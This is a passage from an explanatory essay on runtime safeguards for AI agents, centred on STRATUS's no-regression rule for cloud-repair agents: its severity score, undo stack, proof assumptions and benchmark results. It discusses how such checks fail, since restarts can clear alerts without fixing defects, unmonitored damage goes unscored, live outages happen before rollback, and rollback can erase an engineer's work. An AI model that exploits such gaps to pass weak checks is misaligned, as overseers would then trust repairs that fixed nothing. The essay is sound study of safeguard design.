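If the safeguard approves, the forbidden effect in *H* becomes permanent, and if it rejects, it blocks the legitimate work in *H*′. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a safeguard that approves with probability *p* is wrong about *H* with probability *p* and about *H*′ with probability 1 − *p*, and these always add up to 1.

Cordon's lineage records give its check more of the history, which helps when the missing information is in the runtime. But suppose a client phones to ask for a room from 21 June and an employee types 14 June. The company's records would then be the same as if the client had asked for 14 June. A check that rejected every task it couldn't verify would have to reject a correct booking for 14 June as well as this mistaken one. Only the client can tell the company which date is right, so the check has to include a message to the client before the payment.

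A guarantee is easier to support for rules that a runtime can check against a list of changes, such as "delete no more than ten files". A rule like "book what the client meant" is harder because checking it requires information about the client's intent.

### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems, the networks of servers and programs behind large websites. The agents follow a modest rule that a repair attempt must not leave the system worse off than before. The researchers call this transactional no-regression.

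To apply the rule, STRATUS gives each state *s* of the system a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before a repair, runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. It commits the repair if the severity is the same or lower, and undoes the whole attempt if it is higher.

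STRATUS undoes changes using a stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first. Before each change, it adds the old state of the affected part to the stack. Suppose it changes a program's settings twice and then deletes a running copy of the program. To undo this, it restores the copy, then the settings from before the second change, then those from before the first. STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

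The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands. If a failure starts at severity 15, a committed repair leaves the severity at 15 or below, and undoing a repair returns it to its level before that attempt. The severity between attempts therefore never rises above 15, however many attempts there are.

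With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. Chen, Pan and colleagues also tested it without parts of its recovery method:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Make only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

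Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next one. The benchmark is small, but a gap of six problems out of 13 is hard to attribute to luck alone.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, eight of them by restarting the failing programs one at a time. This worked because the benchmark's artificial faults disappeared after a restart, which a real fault, such as a wrong setting, often wouldn't do. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that restarting can clear the alert in these problems without fixing the defect. STRATUS would commit such a repair, correctly under its own rule, because the severity fell. AIOpsLab's test is also weak, since a repair passes if every service is running afterwards (*Incident-Arena*, 2026).

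The severity score can also miss damage altogether. If an agent deletes an old backup that nothing monitors, no alert appears and the score stays the same. STRATUS also treats three minor alerts as worse than a single serious alert unless someone adjusts how it counts them.

Clark and colleagues retested STRATUS on 90 harder problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5 percent of the failures, the best result of any agent they tried, which they attribute to its ability to undo and retry. Claude Code with the same model repaired 75.6 percent. When they added brief, unrelated faults like those in real systems, STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent while Claude Code stayed at about 76. The agents tended to work on the first problem they found, even if it was one of the unrelated faults. Such faults might also cause errors in a rule based on counting alerts, since a new alert can make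 a good repair look harmful.

These are all laboratory results. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability methods, recommends STRATUS's rule among other practices for agent applications, but says the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Harm done before the rollback

STRATUS's guarantee covers the system before and after each repair attempt, but not during it. In one illustration, an agent replaces a program with a faulty version, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15. Even during a successful upgrade, the severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. The proof treats these middle states as hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers can experience them because STRATUS works on the live system.

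Suppose the travel company's website is down for five minutes during a failed repair, at a time when 40 people a minute would normally try to book. Rollback restores the website, but 200 people have already seen an error page, and some have booked elsewhere. Limiting a repair to 20 commands doesn't prevent this, because one command can take down the website and the next can run for ten minutes.

Trying the repair on a private copy would prevent the outage, since nobody else uses it. But a copy may not reproduce a failure that appears only with thousands of customers online. For such a failure, the company may have to accept some harm during the attempt and set a time limit, after which the runtime undoes the repair whatever the agent is doing.

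### Rollback that destroys other people's work

The guarantee prevents bad effects from becoming permanent, but it doesn't protect good ones. Suppose STRATUS changes a program's settings at 10:00, and an engineer fixes a security hole in the same settings at 10:04. At 10:06, STRATUS decides that its repair has failed and restores the settings from before 10:00, which removes the engineer's fix along with its own change. The severity score may not change, because a reopened security hole doesn't necessarily trigger an alert.

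STRATUS avoids such conflicts between its own agents by letting only one of them make changes at a time. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle several agents making changes at once. The design they describe would not stop an engineer from making changes too. Locking everyone out during a repair would make the assumption true, but would also lock out the engineer during an emergency.

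The runtime could instead compare the current settings with those the agent left, and undo only the changes nobody else has since modified. GitHub's Copilot CLI similarly skips files the user has edited since the agent changed them. This approach protects the engineer's fix but may leave part of the agent's failed repair in place. If the engineer and the agent changed the same line, someone has to resolve the conflict by hand.
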